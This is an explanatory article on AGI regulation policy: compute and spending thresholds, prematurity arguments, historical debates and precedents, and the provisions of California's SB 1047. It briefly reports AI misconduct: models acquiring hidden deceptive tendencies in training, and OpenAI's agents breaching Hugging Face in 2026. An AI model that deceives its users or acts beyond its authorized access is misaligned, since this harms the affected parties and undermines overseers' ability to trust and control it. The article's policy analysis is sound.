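# Whether laws should restrict AGI development, and whether they should target the best-resourced developers

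## Two questions: whether to restrict AGI development by law, and whom to bind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The leading AI companies are trying to build one, and legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have had to consider two disputed questions. The first is whether the law should restrict AGI development now, or whether that is premature while nobody has a workable theory of how to make such systems safe. The second is whether restrictions should bind only a few rich developers and, if so, how a statute can identify them.

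An answer to one question does not settle the other. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants hard caps on the computation that anyone may spend on training or running AI, which is a strict rule for everybody. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would cover only companies with very large AI budgets, but leave open whether the requirements should be "from less to more stringent". Narrow coverage can also go with severe rules. Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially dangerous systems. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act combines broad and narrow coverage, with basic duties for makers of general-purpose models and extra ones for makers of the most advanced.

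The two questions interact in practice, because what a law requires determines the consequences of exempting a developer. If a developer falls below the threshold of a law that only requires disclosure, the public loses a document, but if the law bans a class of system, that developer can legally build the banned system.

### What the law would restrict

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and statutes differ in how they define it. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) paraphrases OpenAI's charter as describing "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most or all tasks. Aguirre's definition requires high autonomy, generality and intelligence together, each at or above the level of the best humans. The choice of definition matters when drafting a bill, because a highly intelligent, general system that works only under constant human supervision would not count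 as AGI under Aguirre's definition, and he would permit it as a tool.

Proposed bans usually target superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Aguirre fears that AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. If he is right about the speed, restrictions that begin only once AGI exists may come too late to prevent superintelligence.

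A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States. Official texts use different terms for the models, such as "dual-use foundation models" in a 2023 US executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the AI Act. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that these terms are not synonyms.

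Laws can regulate the development of AI, meaning what a company may train and how, or its use, meaning what a bank, hospital or employer may do with the finished system. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers rules on use feasible and already under way, but doubts that any country can constrain development, because researchers publish the methods, anyone can rent the computers, and outsiders cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from the computation for a weather forecast. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a problem with rules on use. During training, a model may acquire a tendency to deceive that its users will have little ability to detect. Rules on use can also be more burdensome than rules on development. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who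 sees the advertisement.

Liability leaves development and use unrestricted but makes someone pay after harm occurs. Aguirre wants strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for systems that combine all three of his properties. But the threat of damages deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, so liability is a weak tool against the largest disasters.

### Degrees of restriction

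The main options are ordered roughly from light to severe, though a month's pause may burden a company less than years of licensing.

| Degree | What the developer must do | What officials must know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report safety plans, test results and incidents | What to ask for |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to avoid serious harm | How a careful developer behaves, which a court can decide afterwards |
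| Outside audit | Let independent assessors check its work | What the assessors should check against |
| Prior authorization | Get a public authority's permission before training or release | What evidence is good enough |
| Temporary pause | Stop a kind of development until a date or a condition | When to let it resume |
| Permanent ban | Never build a kind of system | How to recognize that kind of system |

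People who agree on little else support disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes, so sharing it adds little burden. The report also recommends outside assessors, arguing that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology. Koonin would go no further than confidential disclosure to a government body with some power to require fixes, and would not require approval before release because that "implies the ability to stop something".

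Ball and Ramakrishnan place the nuclear power regime, with its site licences and continuous inspection, at the severe end of regulation short of a pause or ban. American policy on prior authorization is unclear. Koonin reports that an executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases anyway, on criteria it has not specified. The group campaigns for a federal statute, so its claim needs independent support, but if the claim is true, the government is in effect requiring permits without a law that establishes them.

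A new law can also reduce restrictions on developers. In the US, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. If a federal disclosure rule preempts a stricter state law, developers are freer than before, so someone who opposes restrictions may support a federal bill because it is weak.

### Ways of picking out developers

Legislators can choose which developers to bind by training compute, money, or tested capability, or by naming firms or kinds of firm. A rule triggered by training compute or tested capability is model-based, meaning it depends on a property of a model. A rule triggered by something like revenue or research spending is entity-based, meaning it depends on a property of the company.

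Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, in the number format that AI chips mostly use. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, and Ball and Ramakrishnan confuse the two when they describe California's threshold. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

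Developers can estimate the quantity before they start. For most large language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition; working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, so

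C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That agrees with the figure Meta published. About 200,000 A100 chips would need a week to do this much computation at full rated speed, which real training never reaches. The model's training compute is almost four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded.

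The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts the formula for some dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) and allows an error of 30%. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only those. Deciding which computation to include in the total is harder than the multiplication. The Commission includes the computation used to generate a developer's private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards, but excludes the training of a parent model whose abilities the developer distils into a new one.

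Heim and Koessler defend the measure because outsiders can verify it, developers know it early, and it rises with cost. Its link to cost affects whom the law would bind. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. But Heim and Koessler want the measure used only as a first filter, and OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, illustrates why. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside California's proposed threshold.

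Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending threshold instead. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to this year. This threshold would need revision less often than a compute threshold, and it would let a regulator examine practices that aren't tied to a single model, such as staff vetting or the protection of trade secrets. A company might split its budget among subsidiaries to avoid the law, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with that tactic. A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms far behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for those firms. Spending and revenue are also not interchangeable measures, since a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell has an enormous budget and no revenue.

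Tested capability is closer to what legislators worry about, but it is harder to measure, and the results often come after the training that a rule was meant to govern. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings legal duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as serving different purposes, and warns against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

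Banking and insurance laws already apply to particular kinds of firm. An article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organization, an industry body under government supervision, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Someone would still have to decide which companies are frontier developers, again on the basis of compute, money or capability. A statute could avoid this problem by naming individual companies, but it would not cover new competitors.

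Legislators can also combine a threshold for models with regulation of the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that one model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP could bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law.

### The two arguments in outline

The argument for restricting development by law runs as follows.

1. A serious failure of an advanced AI system would harm people who did not build it and never agreed to the risk.
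2. Competition punishes restraint: a developer that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not.
3. A developer can withdraw a voluntary pledge when the pledge becomes expensive.
4. Therefore only a rule that binds competitors together can protect outsiders, and the law should supply one.

On the third premise, ARI claims that all three of the top companies have weakened or evaded their safety promises in the past two years. The second premise can also count against a national law. If the competitors that matter include foreign ones, a national law would leave them free to keep racing, and Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication".

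The prematurity argument is the claim that restricting AGI development by law should wait until a workable safety theory exists. Its premises are these.

1. A rule that restricts development for the sake of safety needs a known standard of safety.
2. No such standard exists for AGI.
3. Bad rules persist, because agencies and companies organize themselves around them and legislatures are slow to repeal them.
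4. Therefore legislators should wait.

A workable safety theory is a way to define in advance what would make an advanced AI system safe and to check whether a given system meets that definition. According to Salib and Goldstein, nobody knows how to specify the goals an AI system should have, how to train a capable system to pursue them reliably, or how to audit a trained system to find out which goals it will pursue. For legal use, the theory would have to supply all three methods in a form that an inspector outside the company could apply, and they would have to work for systems more capable than any that researchers had tested.

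That is more than a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A regulator could judge safety cases one at a time without a general theory, but it would have less basis for judging them.

Both camps can accept that the theory is missing. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, concedes that it is "still unclear" what requirements developers should face. Aguirre also accepts this, and concludes that developers should have to guarantee safety before they build the most dangerous systems. The camps disagree about who should bear the burden in the meantime. Not knowing what standards should contain is a serious objection to prior authorization, where an official must say yes or no. It is a much weaker objection to disclosure, which Ball and Ramakrishnan value partly because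 it would help people find out. A ban only needs a definition of what it forbids, not a test of safety.

### The cases

Nine cases test these positions. The debate over postponing AGI from 2000 to 2023 shows the prematurity argument as it was made before much legislation existed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, made the choice of threshold a public dispute, and the EU's AI Act shows what happens to developers who fall below a compute threshold once it is law. Several American states have tried a revenue threshold instead. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tests the claim that developers can restrain themselves, and the press campaign of the same year drew the bluntest conclusion, that only law will stop them. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill form a single case because legislators proposed one and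 a company that such rules would bind proposed the other. The American and British bills to ban superintelligence are the most restrictive. The last case covers proposals to tie the pace of development to safety evidence, which are the most direct attempt to legislate without waiting for a finished theory.

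## Early arguments over postponing AGI by law, 2000 to 2023

Before 2023 hardly any politicians had proposed limits on AGI, so the debate was among engineers, academics and members of online forums. They had no bill to discuss and argued about whether a law limiting AGI could make sense at all.

### Calls to relinquish the technology

In April 2000, Wired published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. His main worry about robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology was that they might copy themselves, so that a single accident could keep spreading. He expected defences to be about as dangerous as the threats, and thought the only realistic choice was to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them,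 which he called relinquishment. After a career trying to make software reliable, he also thought people overestimate their ability to design things.

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which preceded the 1972 treaty banning them. Such weapons are hard to invent and easy to copy, so a country that invents them may end up arming its enemies. The history is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Joy did expect verification to be difficult. Nuclear work was easier to verify because instruments can detect radioactivity and, in 1945, military work was reasonably separable from commercial work. Robotics has commercial uses everywhere, so inspectors would need access to companies' secrets on a scale no treaty had required. A reply the following month, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish,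 the Future* (2000), dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben made a similar call, mainly about genetic engineering, and argued that societies have given up technologies before. His examples were China renouncing seafaring in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries abandoning the pesticide DDT. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in their survey of the field's proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, rejected relinquishment as unworkable because they knew of no general-purpose technology that anyone had given up for good. They pointed out that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that farmers had alternatives to DDT, whereas AGI probably has no substitute.

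Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested a federal board that would review research in dangerous fields and forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Wilson proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate research, or even prohibit it temporarily, once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". McGinnis wanted governments to fund safe AGI research and leave the rest alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favoured regulation because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, though they did not know which kind of regulation would work best.

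Posner's board and Wilson's treaty both rely on experts agreeing about how worried to be, so neither needs a workable safety theory. But the experts would have to reach that agreement without such a theory. The survey also includes an early argument against waiting, from Goertzel and Pitt, who thought that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone. They warned that the time remaining by then might be shorter than the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

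### The 2020 exchange on LessWrong

On 18 November 2020, Otto Barten, an engineer, posted *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Barten (2020) proposed that states postpone AGI until its risks fall below a certain level, which he said might happen "anywhere between soon and never".

He argued that engineers try an idea, "it says boom and then they try something else", and they continue until something works. This approach may not work for AGI, because one bad failure could leave no chance to try again. He thought companies and academics had no incentive to hold back on their own, so he considered some government policy "mandatory, not optional". He also expected the threat of postponement to push companies to spend more on safety.

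The argument depends on the first serious failure being irreversible. AI developers had worked by trial and error for decades, and their failures had been survivable. If lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, developers can make their mistakes early, while they do little harm, but they will learn little from those mistakes if a much more capable system fails in new ways. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle whether the lessons would carry over.

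Barten had already discussed the idea with Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development. Kokotajlo objected that a campaign for postponement would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety, that useful regulation would be very hard to pass, and that a pause might make AGI arrive more suddenly. Chips would continue to improve while AGI research stood still, so whoever resumed the research would have far more computing power than before. Researchers call this unused power a hardware overhang. Barten thought it would matter only if AGI would otherwise have arrived gradually and if the postponement ended before the risks were low, which is an argument against short pauses.

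Other readers then objected to the law itself, starting with the words "safe enough". One commenter asked what chance of irreparable harm is too high, and how anybody would estimate that chance for a particular system. He doubted that officials could answer either question, and thought it would take serious effort for anyone to have answers in time. Barten suggested a limit of perhaps 1%, so that it would hardly matter whether the true risk was 10% or 15%. He wanted the estimates to come from a public body of independent experts, like the Dutch environmental planning agency, because in his experience engineers judge risks less reliably the closer they are to their own work. But estimating the risk is harder than setting a limit. Until someone finds a method, an agency could not certify that any system is below 1%, and the rule would amount to a ban with no end date.

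A commenter who had followed such debates since the 1990s added that safety research might itself bring AGI closer, a point Barten did not answer. A plausible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, and it later helped make chatbots good enough to sell. If safety and AGI research overlap this much, a law that stops AGI research also stops the safety work needed to end the postponement, while an exemption for safety research would let a developer continue by calling its work safety research.

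The same commenter warned that researchers might create AGI by accident, without knowing they were close. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that stopping "AGI research" would require stopping AI research in general, and some neuroscience too, because nobody knew which line of work would lead to AGI. A law triggered by AGI itself would therefore take effect too late. The trigger has to be something officials can measure earlier. A compute threshold is one attempt at this, though nobody in the exchange proposed one. The basis for a threshold already existed, since Gwern Branwen, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, had observed that progress in computing depended on a few expensive chip factories that regulators could easily find.

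Several people doubted that governments would ever agree. Advocates would have to win over one part of a government, then the other parts and their lobbyists, then many other governments that distrust each other, and then persuade them all to obey the rule. Another commenter noted that the reward for cheating grows as more parties comply. Barten replied that the same reasoning would predict no taxes and no action on climate change, yet countries manage some of both. He also doubted that criminals could easily build what well-funded laboratories could not. His reply shows that cooperation is possible. However, partial cooperation may be enough for the climate but not for AGI, because a single defector might cause the disaster.

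The last main objection was that restriction would drive research into secrecy. States that suspected each other of cheating would have a reason to hurry, and outsiders who might notice a fatal mistake could not see the work. The most cautious developers would also drop out first, leaving the reckless ones to continue. This is a serious argument against a ban, but it is weaker against disclosure requirements, which give developers much less reason to hide. One reader drew a similar distinction, saying that it is easier to regulate how people do something than whether they do it. He suggested subsidies for safety research and strict, monitored guidelines for AGI work, modeled on those for nuclear or medical research. Barten thought the idea was worth exploring.

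Byrnes instead wanted to start by persuading the scientific community to take AGI seriously, and he suspected that the law would then be unnecessary. Later evidence counts against this. By 2022 the median machine-learning researcher in a survey gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of destroying humanity, yet the field did not slow down. Researchers who believe in the danger can still feel that they have to compete.

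### Races and ignorant regulators

That survey figure comes from the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which quotes and disputes Byrnes's comment. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thought that people worried about AI applied a double standard. They would spend decades on the enormous technical problem of making superintelligence safe, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious after very little thought. She answered the fear of angering AI researchers as Barten had, by saying that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning.

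Her main contribution is on races. She imagines two developers who each either build or pass. Building costs 1 unit. If only one builds and nothing goes wrong, the builder takes 10 units from the other, and a catastrophe costs both of them 10. Grace works out the cases where catastrophe is impossible, certain, or has a 50% chance. For any probability p of catastrophe once somebody builds, her numbers give a developer these expected payoffs:

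| | If you build | If you pass |
|---|---|---|
| The other builds | −1 − 10p | −10 |
| The other passes | 9 − 20p | 0 |

A lone builder's payoff is −1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p. A developer that passes while the other builds loses 10 whether the rival succeeds or causes a catastrophe. Building is always better if p is below 0.45, and passing is always better if p is above 0.9. Between those values, the best choice is to do whatever the other developer does.

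Grace says that she made up her numbers, so the exact cut-offs mean nothing, but the structure matters for the law. When p is low, both developers would be better off if neither built, but each gains by building anyway, so a rule has to be enforceable. In the middle range, a rule could work with much weaker enforcement, because a developer who is confident that the other won't build has no reason to build either. Without a theory of safety, nobody knows p, which makes this harder. A developer who believes p is 0.1 will build, and a developer who believes it is 0.5 will then build as well.

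In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and capability. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and the rival gets half the benefit of one's own safety work. The best strategy is still to put everything into safety and lose the race. She warns that small changes to the assumptions alter the answer, which undermines confident claims that a careful country has to race.

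Grace also answers the fear that ignorant regulators would write bad rules. She argues that slowing something down takes much less understanding than improving it, and that regulators slow things down by accident all the time. She is probably right about speed, but clumsy rules might not slow dangerous work more than safety work, and the work might move to where regulators can't see it. In one of her examples of restraint, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while by her figures the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is good evidence both that governments can hold back a valuable technology and that bad rules persist, which is a premise of the prematurity argument.

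### The six-month pause letter

In early 2023, *AGI in sight*, an essay on the race between the leading companies, reported that there was "literally no regulation whatsoever" to slow AGI development. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, and its release was about as close to an AGI Sputnik as anything before it. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly.

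The letter called for laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which were meant to ensure that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

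No major laboratory announced that it would comply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, but he did not present this as joining the pause. In July Anthropic released a new model and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. No government imposed a moratorium. In October President Biden signed the executive order with the 10^26 threshold, which required developers to report on large training runs but did not stop them. The letter may have helped make that order possible, though many other events in those months could also have contributed.

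The 2020 exchange had already exposed two weaknesses in these terms. "More powerful than GPT-4" did not specify how to measure power, and OpenAI had not published the model's training compute, so an inspector could not have determined which training runs exceeded the limit. Nobody knew how to show that an advanced system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt either, so a pause that waited for such protocols would not have ended after six months. If the developers had resumed anyway, the pause would have ended with the risks still high, which was Barten's condition for a harmful overhang. But the letter did shift the argument from halting AGI research to halting particular training runs at a few companies, which is far easier to put into a rule.

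### What a missing safety theory supports

The prematurity argument treats the lack of a safety theory as a reason not to regulate. By itself that lack means only that nobody can show that a given advanced system is safe, and that nobody can reliably show that it is dangerous. A conclusion about the law needs a further premise about who has to prove what:

- If developers may build unless someone shows that the system is dangerous, they may build now.
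- If developers may build only after someone shows that the system is safe, they may not build yet.

The lack of a theory is therefore a reason not to regulate yet only for someone who already accepts that development should be allowed by default. Existing law allows some products by default and not others. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, but usually does not have to do so for a new computer program.

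Barten defends the choice of default by arguing that an AGI disaster would be irreversible, while a postponement can end. Defenders of the prematurity argument can answer that delay also harms people. Bostrom (2026) compares the development of superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because people alive today will die of ageing and disease if nothing changes. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But he considers the question from a person-affecting stance, which roughly means counting benefits and harms to particular people and giving no weight to bringing future generations into existence. Giving them weight makes extinction much worse but a few years' delay hardly any worse. Even from the person-affecting stance, Bostrom recommends a brief pause in many of his scenarios, after a quick move to AGI and before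 full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Reversing the burden of proof would make the delay permanent if researchers can learn how to make AGI safe only by building systems close to it. Anyone who defends that default therefore has to say what research may continue during the delay and what result would end it. Both answers depend partly on what safety science can establish today, which a later section discusses.

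The premise that bad rules persist counts against acting early, whichever default is chosen. Legislators can reduce that risk by giving a law an expiry date or by letting an agency revise its standards. Waiting can also become hard to undo, since companies gain money and lobbyists in the meantime.

Many of the objections from 2020 were about the lack of an enforceable rule, which is a separate problem from understanding the hazard. The signatories of the 1972 treaty knew exactly what they were banning, yet they failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. Officials can also enforce a rule about something they barely understand if the rule limits something they can count. A cap on training compute does this, although compute is a crude measure. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, wants developers to wait until "safety, governance and verification" catch up, and so lists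 the problems separately. A breakthrough in safety theory would not help a government find a hidden data centre, nor would better inspection help it decide which models to allow.

### Two precedents: gene splicing and nuclear reactors

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus could infect people. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, mainly those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would put the DNA of animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

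The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with precautions that required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more hazardous. Some of the containment relied on bacteria too weakened to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar guidelines a condition of its grants in 1976. It began to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than feared.

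The pause on gene-splicing experiments fits the case for acting early quite well. The scientists had no theory of which spliced organisms were dangerous, but they could name the experiments to postpone, and the rules became looser as knowledge grew, contrary to the prematurity argument's third premise. But the pause is a poor precedent for a statute, because it was voluntary, the guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, and Congress considered several bills and passed none. Berg's committee was also asking a small profession, largely dependent on public grants, to delay work that nobody was yet selling, whereas the companies that train frontier models have their own money and are competing for customers. Biologists could also cripple a bacterium in ways they could test, while AI developers have no equally dependable way to weaken a model they want to be capable.

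Nuclear power offers a precedent with legal force. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own reactors, but only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. At that time nobody could calculate how likely a serious accident was. The commission's first broad attempt to estimate the probabilities came out in 1975, when dozens of power reactors were already running. Until then officials relied on cautious substitutes. A rule of thumb from 1950 set the distance between a reactor and the public as

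R = 0.01 × √P

where R is the radius in miles of the area to keep empty and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the formula gives 0.01 × √3,000,000 ≈ 17 miles. Companies could not realistically keep so much land empty near the cities that needed the power, and the commission came to accept strong containment buildings in place of distance.

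Licensing had two stages, a permit to build and a later licence to operate. In 1956 the commission let a company start building Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, although the commission's own advisory committee had said the available information did not show that the reactor would be safe there. A labour union sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the company would still have to prove the reactor safe before running it. In 1966, three years after the reactor started up, some of its fuel melted, without significant harm to the public.

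So officials can run a system of prior authorization before they have a full theory of safety. But nuclear officials had far more knowledge and control than an AI regulator would. Physicists knew what the dangerous material was, how much of it a reactor contained and roughly how it would spread, and the government controlled the fuel. Radioactivity is also easy to measure, as Joy observed in Wired. The commission also had to promote nuclear power, which gave it a reason to approve doubtful projects. An agency charged with winning an AI race would have the same conflict. Grace lists nuclear energy among the valuable technologies that safety concerns have held far below their potential, so an opponent of licensing can cite the same history.

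The two-stage licence used for nuclear reactors does not transfer easily to AI. A regulator could issue one permit for training a model and another for releasing it. A reactor without fuel cannot hurt anyone, but a model may become dangerous during training, or while its developer is using it internally, before anyone applies for the second permit.

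## California's SB 1047 and the veto of a spending threshold

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California Senate, introduced SB 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States to place legal duties on AI developers before any harm occurred. The bill would have required developers to take precautions, some of them before training began, whereas President Biden's executive order had left them to decide how careful to be.

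The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill before the final votes. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, expected it to become a de facto national standard. In late August the Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

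### A trigger made of compute and money

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computation would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Developers estimated the cost themselves, but they had to use market prices, so a company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by citing its own lower costs. Salaries and other research spending did not count toward the $100 million.

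A model had to pass both tests, and they coincide at a particular price of computation:

$100,000,000 ÷ 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations.

When computation costs more than $1 per 10^18 operations, the compute threshold is harder to reach. At $2, a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations costs $120 million but is exempt because it uses fewer than 10^26 operations. When computation costs less than $1, the spending threshold is harder to reach. At 50 cents, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations is exempt because it costs $75 million, which is below the $100 million threshold.

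The compute and cost thresholds each make up for a weakness in the other. A fixed compute threshold alone would cover smaller and smaller companies as training costs fell. A cost threshold alone would depend on the price of renting chips, so if that price rose, the law could cover a model no more capable than those exempt the year before. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

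The bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then had the same duties as any other developer of a covered model.

### What developers would have had to do

SB 1047 would have required the developer to write a safety protocol before training a model. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", how those tests allowed for later changes to the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer also had to publish a copy, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed,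 and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request.

SB 1047 would also have required the developer, before training, to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, though not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have needed protection against theft and tampering.

**Reasonable care against critical harms.** The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

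- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere as a critical harm. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The same rules applied before the developer used the model internally for anything beyond training,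 testing and legal compliance, so they covered some dangers that a release permit would come too late to prevent.

The bill would have required an independent auditor to check the developer's compliance every year from 2026. It would also have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement, and the developer to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours.

**Protection for whistleblowers.** Under the bill, developers of covered models could not stop employees from telling the state that the company was breaking its safety duties, or punish them for doing so. Employees could also report an unreasonable risk from any of the company's models, including those too small to be covered.

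SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a fine if a violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could be up to 10% of the market cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages, or a court order against a violation that had not yet hurt anyone.

The bill therefore required disclosure, a duty of care and outside audits, but not prior authorization. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that developers would assess their own risks and would not need an agency's permission to train or release a model.

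The bill did not define how much care was reasonable. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill could therefore work without a theory of what makes an advanced model safe, since a judge could still see that a company had skipped tests its competitors ran.

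The comparison is less useful if the whole industry is careless, a problem American courts have dealt with in other industries. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though carrying radios was not yet general practice. The judges could name a cheap device that would have helped, but in an AI case there might be no proven safeguard, and then the lack of a theory would matter again.

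### The bill applied to three companies

Suppose 10^18 operations cost $1. One company trains a model for $150 million, a start-up trains its own for $5 million, and a third company fine-tunes the first company's model. Whether SB 1047 would have covered the third company depends on how much it spends on fine-tuning.

| What the company does | Operations | Position under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model for $150 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | All the duties, with a fine of up to $15 million for a first harmful violation and $45 million for a later one |
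| Trains a model for $5 million | 5 × 10^24 | None of the duties |
| Fine-tunes the first model for $2 million | 2 × 10^24 | None of the duties |
| Fine-tunes it for $15 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | None of the duties, but the result is a "derivative" that the first company must consider |
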